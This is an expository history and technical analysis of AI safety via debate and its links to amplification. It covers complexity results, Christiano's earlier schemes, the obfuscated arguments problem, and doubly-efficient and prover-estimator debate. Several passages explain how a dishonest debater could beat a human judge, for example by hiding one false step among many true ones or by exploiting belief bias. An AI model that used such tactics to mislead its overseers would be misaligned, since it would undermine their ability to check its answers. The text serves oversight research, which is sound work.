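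The judge's work grows slowly as the range of numbers grows. For all the numbers with up to 200 binary digits, the agents would need about 200 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number at the end. But Alice has to know the correct total, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. Working these out with the counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly $2^{100}$ steps (about $10^{30}$), so no real agent could play this game well.

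Irving, Christiano and Amodei described their complexity arguments as "analogies only" and didn't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They concluded that, at least in theory, the agents' abilities could set the limit instead of the judge's. They also acknowledged that the judge in their model is limited but never makes mistakes. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) called the assumption of unlimited debaters too strong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already designed debates in 2023 in which the honest side needs only polynomial computation, even against an opponent with no such limit.

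Repeated halving can also fail when a simulation involves chance. Suppose the agents disagree about a simulation of 1,000 coin tosses, and Alice claims that every toss came up heads. Bob can make her defend any single toss, but heads is a plausible result for one toss. The judge therefore finds no wrong step, although the whole sequence has a probability of about one in $10^{301}$. Irving and colleagues noted that the question could include the random numbers, so that everyone would have to use the same ones. The theorem would then apply, but practical agents probably couldn't learn to play that version, especially if the simulation was chaotic.

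### Older games with two powerful players

Computer scientists had studied similar games for decades. In 1981, Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer asked, in different terminology, what an efficient checker could verify by following an argument between two players with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit them with introducing the question.

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), first presented at a cryptography conference in 1988, describes a setup very similar to Christiano's advisers. Two lawyers have studied every detail of a court case, and the judge has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to learn the facts, the other wants to fool the judge, and the judge doesn't know which is which.

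In their simplest procedure, the judge shows both lawyers the starting position of a game and asks which player can force a win. If they agree, the judge accepts their answer. If they disagree, each plays the side they said would win, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and see who wins. Every problem in PSPACE can be turned into such a game, so the judge can solve all of them. With more than two lawyers, the judge makes two who disagree play each other, discards the loser, and repeats this until the rest agree. This works as long as at least one lawyer is truthful, however many others cheat.

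The 2018 game is harder in one respect than the setting Feige and colleagues studied, where one of the two lawyers always tells the truth and any answer they agree on must therefore be right. Neither debate agent is certain to be truthful, so both can agree on a wrong answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that the reward would produce the honest player that Feige and colleagues assumed.

Earlier work had also used the word "debate". In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to listen to more than a tiny part of a debate between two candidates. They defined a tree of all possible debates, in which each debate is one path and the two players' strategies together determine which path they follow. Irving and colleagues used the same tree structure in their Alaska and Bali example.

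Condon and colleagues also required much less of the judge. They proved that the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is, with only a limited chance of error. This works because the players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which spreads the information across many bits. A person listening to an argument in English could not use this method.

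Other researchers later used the term "debate", as in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (2012). Theorists had also gone beyond PSPACE. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) describes proofs with rival provers as zero-sum games. It credits Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian with helping to show that one such model covers every problem a computer can solve in exponential time, a class that contains PSPACE.

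The theorem in the 2018 paper was therefore an application of known results. The new step was to treat the limited checker as a person and the two players as AI systems that learn from that person's verdicts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for wanting two players in this setting. A checker can verify any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful prover, but the theorem that establishes this fails if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. Competing provers can still make efficient checking possible in that case. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and develops efficient methods for some computations that consult a black box.

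### What Christiano's schemes contributed

The table below compares the 2018 game with the four earlier schemes. In the first row, "the user" is the person who wants advice from unconcerned experts.

| Scheme | Who picks the sides | What earns a reward | How a dispute narrows | What the judge does | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, *Human arguments and AI control* | The user: one expert recommends, the other objects | Being more persuasive | No rule given | Decides who was more persuasive | None given |
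| Teams A and B, *Adversarial collaboration* | The employer | For A, a plan that sounds good or survives criticism; for B, exposing a significant flaw | Several rounds of rebuttal | Decides whether the flaws are serious; may call a tie | None given |
| Bets, *Of arguments and wagers* | The arguers, who already have opinions | Winning bets about the judge's opinion | Bets on subclaims | Hears only disputes whose bets pay for the time | None given |
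| Two advisers, *Advisor games* | The researchers | A high score for the judge, or a low one | Bisection, if both advisers can run the same program | Accepts one adviser's decision | Researchers supply one adviser and look for a hostile one |
| Debate, 2018 | Each agent | The judge's verdict | Each statement answers the last, along one line | Decides who said the most useful true thing | Self-play |

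The 2018 game lacks bets, ties and the stronger critic. Without bets, the judge must decide from a single line of argument, which is awkward when a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggested that agents could state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the agent had overstated its confidence.

The reader who had asked about the passport saw a problem with this too. Even if Alice is well calibrated, she will be overconfident about some points and underconfident about others. Bob can study half of her points twice as carefully and attack the one she has overstated most. Christiano, replying in the discussion of the paper by Irving and colleagues, was fairly optimistic about finding a remedy. He suggested training models to predict how a debate about a subquestion would end. Judy had used betting odds for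 the same purpose in 2014. Brown-Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 by making one of the two debaters an estimator, whose only job is to give probabilities for the other's subclaims.

Two of Christiano's other ideas reappear in the 2018 paper as optional variations. One is the shared mental state, which becomes access to the other debater's activations from earlier steps. Irving and colleagues wrote that this would make deliberate lies by one debater, Alice, trivial for the other, Bob, to discover, though not necessarily to refute, because Bob would still have to convince a judge who can't see the activations. Training would have to treat the shared activations as fixed, since Alice might otherwise learn to adjust them to influence Bob.

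The other idea is to replace an agent partway through, as the employer replaces team A after rejecting its plan. Irving and colleagues suggested using a new pair of agents for each step of a debate and having the judge choose a winner from each pair. The seventh Alice would then have no reason to defend a lie told by the second. However, this makes judging harder. An amateur can see who won a game of Go but often can't say which moves were mistakes.

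The October 2018 version of the paper does not cite Chandra, Feige, Condon or any of Christiano's essays about opposing arguers. Its only general source on complexity theory is Sipser's textbook. The missing citations are weak evidence that the authors developed debate independently of the essays, since Christiano wrote the essays and co-wrote the paper. In the online discussion, he traced the idea of sharing activations to one of his earlier posts and mentioned his "main argument in favor of debates in 2015".

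## How far debate depended on amplification

Irving and colleagues wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Amplification is a surprising source for debate because nobody argues in it.

### Splitting a question into subquestions

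Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained amplification to Daniel Filan in 2021 using the holiday question from the debate paper. A person deciding where to go might split the question into which climates they like, how much the flights cost, and whether their passport is ready, and give each subquestion to a different copy of an AI system. The person then combines the answers and chooses a destination, such as Bali.

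Developers then train the system to give that answer directly from the original question. The new system can do alone what used to take a person and several copies of the old one. The person can use copies of the new system to answer a harder question, such as how a family with conflicting tastes should plan its next five holidays, and the developers train the system on that answer too.

The gains could be very large. Suppose the system starts out as good as one person, every question splits into three, and training works perfectly. After one round, the system can do the work of four people, one person plus three helpers. After two rounds, each helper can do the work of four people, so the system can do the work of 13. After ten rounds, it can do the work of 88,573. In practice, each round would probably introduce mistakes, and later rounds would build on them.

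Barnes described the ideal behind this as a person who can ask questions of copies of themselves, who can ask further copies, and so on. Everyone in this imaginary tree tries to give a good answer, so the hope is that the final answer will be trustworthy.

To save human time, developers also train AI models to split questions and combine answers. Irving and colleagues describe three modules. The Answerer answers questions, the Questioner breaks a question into subquestions, and the Checker uses the subquestions and their answers to answer the original question. All three learn by imitating examples of the right output, which is called supervised learning. The Questioner can also receive the answer to one subquestion before producing the next. If the fares rule out going abroad, for instance, it needn't produce one about passports. Once the modules are trained, the user needs only the Answerer,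 just as someone using debate can stop after an agent's opening answer.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested amplification on algorithmic problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They noted that it closely resembles expert iteration, a method related to the training of Go programs, but has no external reward function. The rules of Go determine who won a game, whereas in amplification the only evidence that an answer is good is that it came from combining good answers to easier questions.

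### From explanations to flaws

Irving gave a fuller account of debate's origins in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). He said he arrived at the idea by thinking about amplification and talking a lot with Christiano. He worried that splitting up questions, as amplification does, would be inefficient. If a safe training method is much less efficient than an unsafe one, developers who want the most capable system have a reason to choose the unsafe one.

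Irving was also thinking about adding modules to help people check answers. Suppose an AI system tells a town council that an old bridge will last another twenty years, and the council can't tell whether this is true. A second module explains the answer by citing a stress analysis. The council can't follow the analysis, so a third module explains that, and the council may need a fourth to explain the third's explanation. Irving said that for a long time this felt like "ridiculous epicycles", with no clear end.

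Then DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo came out, and Irving thought of a different job for the modules. The second module could look for flaws in the answer, and the third could look for flaws in the second module's objection. In the bridge example, the objection might be that the stress analysis left out the cables. The reply might be that a separate inspection covered the cables last spring, with the page number. The council can check that page without understanding the stress analysis.

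The second module wins if the answer fails, and the third wins if the objection fails. The third is therefore on the same side as the first, and a fourth would be on the same side as the second. A chain of any length is a zero-sum game between two sides, and AlphaGo had shown how strong machine learning could become at such games. Irving and colleagues opened their paper with a similar progression from flaws in answers to flaws in flaws, which supports the account Irving gave ten months later.

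AlphaGo was also relevant to Irving's worry about efficiency. It explored many possible continuations before choosing a move, and Irving had noticed that this search helped in training as well as in play, because the program learned from the better moves that the search produced. The extra computation used for slow deliberation could therefore make a system stronger.

This detail suggests a date because it fits AlphaGo Zero better than the original AlphaGo. The AlphaGo that DeepMind described in January 2016 learned from human games and from playing against itself, and used search when playing a match. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned from its own searches. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which Christiano first posted on 19 October 2017, describes the process. One part of the program suggests promising moves, and 1,600 steps of search use these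 suggestions to choose a move. The first part is then trained to predict that choice.

If Irving meant AlphaGo Zero, the idea of debate came to him in the seven months before the paper appeared. Filan (2021) said Christiano went to OpenAI after finishing his PhD in 2017, which fits this timing. But Irving and Christiano could have talked before they were colleagues, and Irving may have remembered two versions of AlphaGo as one.

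Christiano and Irving seem to have taken different lessons from the program. Christiano saw it as a model for amplification, in which a person working with several copies of an AI system does the job of the search, and the system learns to reach the same result directly. This doesn't need an opponent. Irving was also interested in the search, but the competition between players led him to debate. Somebody wins a game of Go even if both players are bad, so a program can always learn from the result. In a debate, the judge's verdict provides the same kind of result.

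In a later interview, published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano mentioned an "on-paper argument" that debate and amplification should be very similar. He added that people who had started with one method were now running experiments that looked more like the other.

When Filan asked Barnes whether Christiano had come up with debate, she replied that he had come up with amplification and worked with Irving, who had come up with debate. This agrees with Irving's account, but she may have heard it from him, since he had hired her to run debate experiments.

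### The whole tree or one path

Debate and amplification are both meant to approximate what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for a very long time. Nobody can think for that long, so amplification divides the thinking into a tree of subquestions, and debate divides it into a tree of possible arguments and replies.

Irving and colleagues matched the three modules of amplification to the two debaters and the judge.

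| Job | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an answer | The Answerer, trained on the combined answers | One debater, rewarded for winning |
| Choosing what to examine next | The Questioner, trained on people's subquestions | The other debater, rewarded for winning |
| Deciding the result | The Checker, trained on people's conclusions | The judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdict |
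| Feedback | At each step | On the whole debate |
| Usual training | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |

The biggest difference between amplification and debate is the Questioner. It imitates the questions that people ask, so nothing pushes it to find questions they would never think of, whereas a debater can make any objection that might win.

Debate trains systems by reinforcement learning, which gives them only a score and no example to imitate. When a debater loses after six statements, it may be unclear which of them caused the loss. The debater may also learn to win by misleading the judge. In the online discussion of the debate paper, Irving said that amplification seemed less adversarial because it used pure supervised learning, but that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely heavily on this.

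An amplification tree gives the right answer if all of its subanswers are right and the person combines them correctly. Suppose the copies have answered the traveller's questions about climate, fares and passports, and the answer about fares is wrong. In amplification, that mistake goes into the final answer. In a debate, a strong opponent would object only to the answer about fares. If that answer depends on several smaller claims, the opponent would pick out the false one and do the same at each level below, so following one path through the tree is enough to expose the mistake.

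Barnes said the two trees are related but slightly different. One contains all the claims that support an answer, and the other contains every reply a debater could make, including the bad ones.

Following a single path also makes debate easier to test with people. Barnes pointed out that an amplification tree with 30 questions would need 30 participants, because nobody answering one part should know what is in the others. A debate needs two debaters and a judge.

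### Ten levels or two statements

Irving and colleagues used the holiday question to show that some questions need a much deeper tree in amplification than in debate. Suppose there are 1,024 possible destinations and a person can compare any two of them. In amplification, the person could divide the list in half, ask for the best destination in each half, and compare the results. The copies would divide their halves in the same way until each had only two destinations to compare. This takes ten levels, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and 1,023 comparisons in total.

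Debate needs only two statements, because Bob can beat any destination except the best. With a million destinations, amplification would need about 20 levels, while debate would still need two statements. For $n$ destinations, Irving gave the depth of debate as $O(1)$, which stays constant as $n$ grows, and the depth of amplification as $O(\log n)$, which grows in proportion to the logarithm of $n$.

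The number of levels also depends on how many subquestions a person can handle at once. Irving suggested between two and ten in the Future of Life Institute interview. Someone who could choose the best of ten places would need only four levels to compare 1,024 destinations. A debater can choose from a vast number of possible statements, so a short debate can cover a lot. But the agents have to do the searching that the tree would have done. Alice needs to know the best destination, and if she names the wrong one, Bob needs to know a better one.

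Debate doesn't have this advantage for every question. If Alice gives a false figure for the average height of 1,024 people, she and Bob have to keep halving the group, as in the prime-counting example, until they reach a single person. That takes ten rounds, the same as the number of levels in the amplification tree. Irving thought it would be "super embarrassing" if a complicated safety method couldn't answer such a simple question quickly.

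He suggested letting the judge measure one randomly chosen person and penalise Alice by the square of her error. If she claims an average of $c$, the true average is $\mu$, and the randomly chosen person's height is $H$, her expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c-H)^2\right] = \operatorname{Var}(H) + (c-\mu)^2$$

Alice can't change the first term, which measures how much people's heights vary. The second term is zero only if she gives the true average, so that is her best answer. This method makes the debate very short, but it only works when the judge can sample whatever the question is about. Irving did not have a similar solution for a forecaster who has studied years of weather and simply feels that it will rain tomorrow.

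### Missing the right question or the right fact

Amplification can fail when a person doesn't think of an important subquestion. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that differed only in whether the name sounded white or black. Employers were significantly more likely to contact the applicant with the white-sounding name.

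An employer using amplification might ask about an applicant's education, experience and references. Prejudice could affect each answer without the employer noticing, and the employer might never ask whether the applicant's name had made a difference. A debater could raise that question, and an employer who doesn't want to be racist would probably see why it mattered.

Irving said he disagreed with Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, another researcher interested in amplification, about how people should split up questions. The other two were more inclined to begin with questions about reasoning. A traveller, for example, would ask for a good way to choose a holiday before asking about climates and fares. An employer might ask what usually biases people who read CVs, and so discover the problem with names. Irving thought this could get messy, and that people would need a lot of training before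 their subquestions reliably covered everything important. He expected debate to be "cognitively kinder", because the agents point out what matters.

But the agents can miss things too. In another of Irving's examples, Alice claims that there are no black swans, when there is exactly one in the world. Bob can refute her by saying where it is, but only if he can find it. Suppose the world has 1,024 regions and Bob can search 100 of them. He has about a 10% chance of finding the swan, so Alice would usually win with a false answer, and training would reward her for it. She may not be lying, because in self-play she and Bob are the same network, so she may not know about the swan either.

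With amplification, no one has to guess the right region. A person can divide the world in half, and the copies can keep dividing it for ten levels, until each has one region to search. One copy finds the swan, and its answer corrects the answers at every level above it. Irving thought this might be amplification's biggest advantage.

However, amplification has this advantage only if the system can answer the questions about individual regions. Most trees are too large to work through completely, so the system has to learn from a small part of the tree and generalise to the rest. An Answerer that has seen hundreds of regions without black swans may answer that the next one has none either.

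### Making the questioner an opponent

A small change to amplification brings it much closer to debate. Developers can reward the Questioner for helping the Checker find inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers, instead of training the Questioner to imitate people.

Suppose an Answerer recommends rejecting a job applicant. An ordinary Questioner might ask about the applicant's education and experience, because that is what most people ask about. An adversarial Questioner might ask the Answerer to assess the same CV under a different name. If the Answerer now recommends an interview, the Checker can see that something is wrong. The Answerer can avoid this only by giving assessments that don't depend on the name.

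Two capable agents now have opposing aims, and the Checker acts much like a judge. The holiday question needs only a short exchange again, because the Questioner can respond to "Alaska" by asking whether Bali would be better. But amplification may lose its advantage in the black swan case. If the Checker examines only the region that the Questioner chooses, a Questioner that doesn't know where the swan is will probably choose the wrong region.

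Developers can also make debate more like amplification by training the debaters on human-written statements. Irving and colleagues called the equivalence "far from exact", mainly because feedback and training differ, but thought developers could adjust these in either direction. The adversarial Questioner also doesn't have to defend an answer of its own. In that respect it is closer to team B in Christiano's story about the employer than to a debater in the 2018 game.

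Developers can train with either debate or amplification alone, but the reasons to expect the two methods to work are much less independent. Both rely on dividing a large argument into parts that a person can judge, and they correspond to two definitions of PSPACE, one based on games and the other on recursion. In 2018, Irving thought it was too early to tell them apart in practice. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe OpenAI research from the second half of 2019 that followed from the debate paper, and call it closely related to amplification.

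In an interview with Filan (2022), *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that debate in the most general sense is just the idea of models critiquing themselves. A model can do this without a tree of subquestions, so debate in this sense doesn't depend on amplification. But this definition is so broad that it would also include a model checking its own essay for spelling mistakes. The 2018 method rests on the more ambitious claim that a short exchange can reveal whether a very large argument is sound, and that claim has a close counterpart in amplification.

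### What the methods need from people

Debate requires a person who can judge, while amplification in its ordinary form requires people who can also ask the right questions. According to Irving and colleagues, debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie when a human judges, whereas amplification assumes that lying is harder than questioning a lie when humans both judge and ask the questions. If amplification uses an adversarial Questioner, people no longer have to think of the questions.

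This makes debate less demanding for people, but evidence against one method's assumptions may also count against the other. If people can't recognise a bad argument after somebody has pointed out the flaw, they will probably also make mistakes when combining subanswers. Irving gave an example in a 2026 interview with Tom Reed. OpenAI's experiments with human debaters had run into complicated false arguments in which neither side could locate the mistake. He said amplification, and any other method in which AI systems help people supervise them, could have the same problem.

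Filan asked Barnes whether very capable systems might find arguments that people wrongly believe. Barnes thought that if this problem existed, it would affect debate but only might affect amplification. Debate directly rewards an agent for convincing the judge. Amplification, at least in its supervised form, trains the system to imitate answers that people have put together, so training gives the system less incentive to search for the most persuasive answer.

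### The essays that came before amplification

Christiano's early essays are the best evidence that debate didn't need amplification. He wrote about bets between Alice and Bob in 2014, and probably about the employer's two teams and the two competing experts by the end of 2015. He published several posts on amplification, under that name, in October 2016, but he evidently didn't need it to think of having AI systems argue in front of a person. He was still referring to his 2015 argument for debates when the 2018 paper appeared.

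The order of the ideas is less clear than these dates suggest. *Approval directed agents*, from December 2014, already described a human rating an AI system's actions, possibly with many assistants. Christiano may have been developing both approaches at the same time, even though he named amplification later.

None of this shows that the essays influenced Irving. When he explained to the Future of Life Institute how he arrived at debate, he credited amplification, his conversations with Christiano and AlphaGo, but not the essays. The omission is only moderate evidence against their influence, because the interviewer had asked about the technical motivations for debate, not its history. Christiano could also have mentioned the bets or the two teams in conversation without Irving connecting them to anything in writing. But Irving readily credited Christiano, and his route from explanations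 to flaws makes sense without the essays.

The similarities between the essays and the 2018 game can't settle how far debate depended on amplification, because people who want a weak judge to learn from stronger experts may well arrive at similar games independently. The two lawyers that Feige and colleagues described in 1990 are in some ways closer to debate than any of Christiano's schemes, and the 2018 paper doesn't cite that work either.

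The direct evidence suggests that Irving's path to debate depended on amplification, although the general idea of opposing arguers did not depend on it. The main uncertainty is Christiano's part in his conversations with Irving. If Christiano described his earlier schemes before Irving thought of replacing explanations with objections, those schemes may have contributed much more to debate than the published accounts suggest. Notes or messages from late 2017 might show whether he did.

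## Is a lie harder to defend than to refute?

Debate and amplification both work only if false answers are at a disadvantage when a person judges them. For debate, Irving and colleagues' central claim was that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They regarded its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question.

Christiano's earlier schemes relied on weaker versions of this assumption. The employer needed good plans to look good however clever team B was. Judy needed a few experts who wanted to argue for the truth, and the judge in *Advisor games* needed a friendly adviser whose explanations worked better than chance. The user who consulted two unconcerned experts needed the more persuasive one to be right more often than not. In the betting scheme and *Advisor games*, somebody already wants the judge to get the right answer. The agents in a debate are rewarded only for winning,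 so they will be honest only if the truth has enough of an advantage.

### What would follow from the claim

Irving and colleagues wrote that if the claim is true, developers can hope for three more things. The first is that at every equilibrium, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The second is that self-play or similar training can find strategies close to an equilibrium and stay there. The third is that this training produces agents about as strong as AI systems trained without any safety measures.

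The hope for honest equilibria comes closest to following from the claim that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Suppose that attempts to refute a lie succeed 60% of the time, and that neither agent gains from speaking first. Bob can then win half his debates by copying Alice's strategy. If Alice lies on one question in ten, he can refute her on that question and copy her on the other nine, which raises his win rate to 51%. Because Bob does better this way than by copying her every time, Alice's occasional lying cannot be part of an equilibrium. But this argument only covers lies that Bob can refute, and it doesn't show that Alice will volunteer everything the judge needs to know.

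The hope about training is less well supported, because self-play comes with no guarantees. Real agents would only get near an equilibrium anyway. Irving and colleagues hoped that such agents would sometimes miss arguments but not intentionally mislead anyone, though they called this "far from a solid argument".

Training by debate may produce a weaker agent, because the agent may need extra capacity to learn to argue as well as to answer. Irving and colleagues replied that ordinary training often needs helper networks too, and that looking for objections to your own view is a good way to think. They also suggested that people may not want answers an AI system can't explain. That is a reason to accept a weaker system, but a competitor might not accept one.

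### Judges who get it wrong

Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both agents accept but the judge does not, and he may not have room to defend them all in one line of argument. The underlying problem is what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one believes its conclusion.

Irving and colleagues suggested training judges, giving more weight to the better ones, or taking a majority vote. A vote helps only if the judges' mistakes are fairly independent and most judges are usually right. The majority of three judges who are each right 60% of the time is right about 65% of the time, but if a shared prejudice lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, that falls to about 35%, assuming their remaining errors are independent. The agents would also learn to influence the judges' bias,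 which would help only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

The judge may also lack the concepts that an argument uses. In one of the paper's examples, the agents argue about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that her denial contradicts what she has accepted. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and it is unclear how often such a check would work. People routinely reason with concepts they can't define precisely enough for anyone to check this way.

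Debate has a similar problem with evidence that needs combining. Suppose each of ten independent clues is twice as likely to appear if a suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent. Together they multiply the odds of guilt by 1,024, which turns odds of one to a thousand into slightly better than even. If the debate narrows to one clue, the judge sees only evidence that doubles the odds. The agents can instead argue about a summary of all ten, but then the judge has to accept the method of combining them, and an agent may be unable to convince the judge that an unfamiliar method is sound.

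Irving and colleagues thought it would be fine if debates on such questions ended in an honest admission of ignorance, but the danger is that a debater wins by lying.

### A mistake that neither side can find

A better judge would help with all of these problems. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described another problem, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem, that remains even if the judge never makes a mistake.

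Suppose Alice wants to convince the judge that a certain 617-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob knows she is wrong, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice argues that if the number had factors, one would be no bigger than its square root. She divides the range up to the square root into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor.

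Nine of her ten claims are true. Bob has to challenge the false one, but neither he nor Alice knows which it is. If he guesses, he has a 10% chance of being right. Alice then divides the part he chose into ten smaller parts, and he has to guess again. After three rounds, the chance that he has guessed right every time is one in a thousand, and it takes about 300 rounds to get down to single numbers. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will win. To choose correctly every time, Bob would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do that with ordinary computers.

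This is the same halving game that exposed a false count of the primes up to 100. It worked there because Bob knew which half was wrong.

The judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because Bob might use one to defend a correct answer. Suppose he gives a long proof that his test is reliable, and Alice replies that one of the steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. To the judge, this looks much the same as the dispute over Alice's lie, since every step the judge checks seems correct and one agent insists that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge distrusts such arguments to keep Alice's lie from surviving, Bob's correct proof fails too.

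Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could probably explain why a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They worried more about the physics questions in their experiments, since it seemed possible to construct such arguments for all of them. An honest debater might recognise a bad argument from an intuition built on many earlier problems but have no way to convey that intuition to the judge.

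They also gave a method for defending any false claim, $F$. Alice picks a statement $A$ that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$, meaning "if $A$, then $F$". Because $F$ is false, $A \Rightarrow F$ is false when $A$ is true and true when $A$ is false, so exactly one of her two assertions is false. She then defends each assertion with two more, using new uncertain statements $B$ and $C$.

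| Is $A$ true? | The other statement that matters | Alice's only false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| No | $B$ is true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| No | $B$ is false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| Yes | $C$ is true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| Yes | $C$ is false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

Three of the four assertions are true, and nobody can tell which one is false without knowing about $A$, $B$ and $C$. Each further level doubles the number of assertions, so after ten levels there are 1,024, and still only one is false.

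This problem is worse when fewer mistakes are enough to make a conclusion false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 30 of them at random. If a false conclusion requires at least 100 wrong steps, the judge will find a mistake about 96% of the time. If one wrong step is enough, the chance can be as low as 3%. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when the argument is fairly small or robust to a few mistakes, so that a random search would be likely to find a flaw.

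This greatly reduces what debate promised. The 2018 theorem covered everything in the complexity class PSPACE. With debaters of limited power, Barnes and Christiano thought the judge could trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those for which somebody could write out the whole argument and a fast, randomised checker could verify it. This also weakens the hope that debate can be used without any loss of strength, because experts can be justifiably 90% confident about many things for which they could never write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

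The central claim combines the ability to find a mistake with the ability to refute it, and here Bob has only the second. He can tell that Alice is lying and could easily refute her if he knew where the mistake was, but he loses because finding it is harder than making it.

### Limiting the honest side's work

Brown-Cohen and colleagues offered a partial answer in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate. The honest agent must be able to win with not much more computation than it would need to solve the problem, even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

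In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If there are 10,000 steps, Bob may have to check them all, but he never has to guess. Alice couldn't use her argument about the 617-digit number here, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor, and there are far too many.

Another version handles random events, such as the 1,000 simulated coin tosses that Alice claimed had all come up heads. For each toss, each agent supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. For a fair coin, a result of up to 0.5 might count as heads. If either agent chooses its numbers at random, the results are random too, so Alice can no longer choose how the tosses come out.

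The same method handles questions on which people disagree, as in the caffeine example, where human raters checked a model's estimate. The theorem for this version assumes that if every judgement shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ points, where $K$ is a fixed number.

The amount of human judgement then depends on $K$ and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be large. The published protocol needs $192 \times (150K)^2 \times \log 100$ judgements of the disputed step, which is about 20 million when $K$ is 1. A more careful proof might reduce this number, but for now the theorem only shows how the number of judgements grows, not how many would be practical for a developer.

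The theorems also assume that the agents can predict human judgements accurately, since only the judge consults real people. The whole argument must be short enough for an agent to write out and clear enough for people with plenty of time to check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people give wrong answers to some of the questions.

Having to write everything out removes much of what made debate attractive. In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this a "significant sacrifice". In a debate over a large change to a computer program, the agent defending the change would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

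### Putting probabilities on the other side's claims

The 2025 paper returns to breaking an argument into subclaims, but it gives the agents different jobs. Alice, the prover, supplies the subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and must break that subclaim down in turn. Bob now only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt instead of finding the mistake.

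Alice makes ten claims about where the factors are not. Bob knows that exactly one is false, so he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and her conclusion no chance. Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, and the judge could immediately settle whether the claim is true. Her reward is 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, minus Bob's estimate.

| The claim Alice picks | How often | Alice's reward |
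|---|---|---|
| True | 9 times in 10 | 0.1 |
| False | 1 time in 10 | −0.9 |

On average she gets nothing. Saying that 90% is too high reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. Under the older rules, she would have won nine times in ten.

In the full protocol, the judge settles only the last round. In earlier rounds, Alice earns a reward by spotting that Bob's estimate for a claim doesn't match what his estimates for its subclaims imply. Later rounds are worth more, so if Bob lies at first but eventually has to tell the truth, an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses.

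Even an honest Alice may earn little for exposing Bob's error. Suppose all ten of her claims are true, and her conclusion needs all ten. Bob can again say 90% for each claim and 0% for the conclusion. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but Alice can earn only 0.1 for pointing out his error on any one claim. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ should be small. For the ten claims, $\rho$ is 10.

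A conclusion is more stable when it has several independent sources of support. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most of the studies do. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If someone picks those two at random, each of the eight has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion changes for certain, so $\rho$ is 4. In training, with five levels of ten subclaims, an agent that challenged claims at random might need around 100,000 debates to catch one mistake. For stable arguments with $\rho$ equal to 4, the figure is about 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

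The theorem's guarantee that an honest prover does well assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up and knows a stable way to break down the problem. The guarantee against a dishonest prover doesn't require stability, but it holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also requires Bob to have more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows as $2^{3q}$ with the number of subclaims, $q$. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

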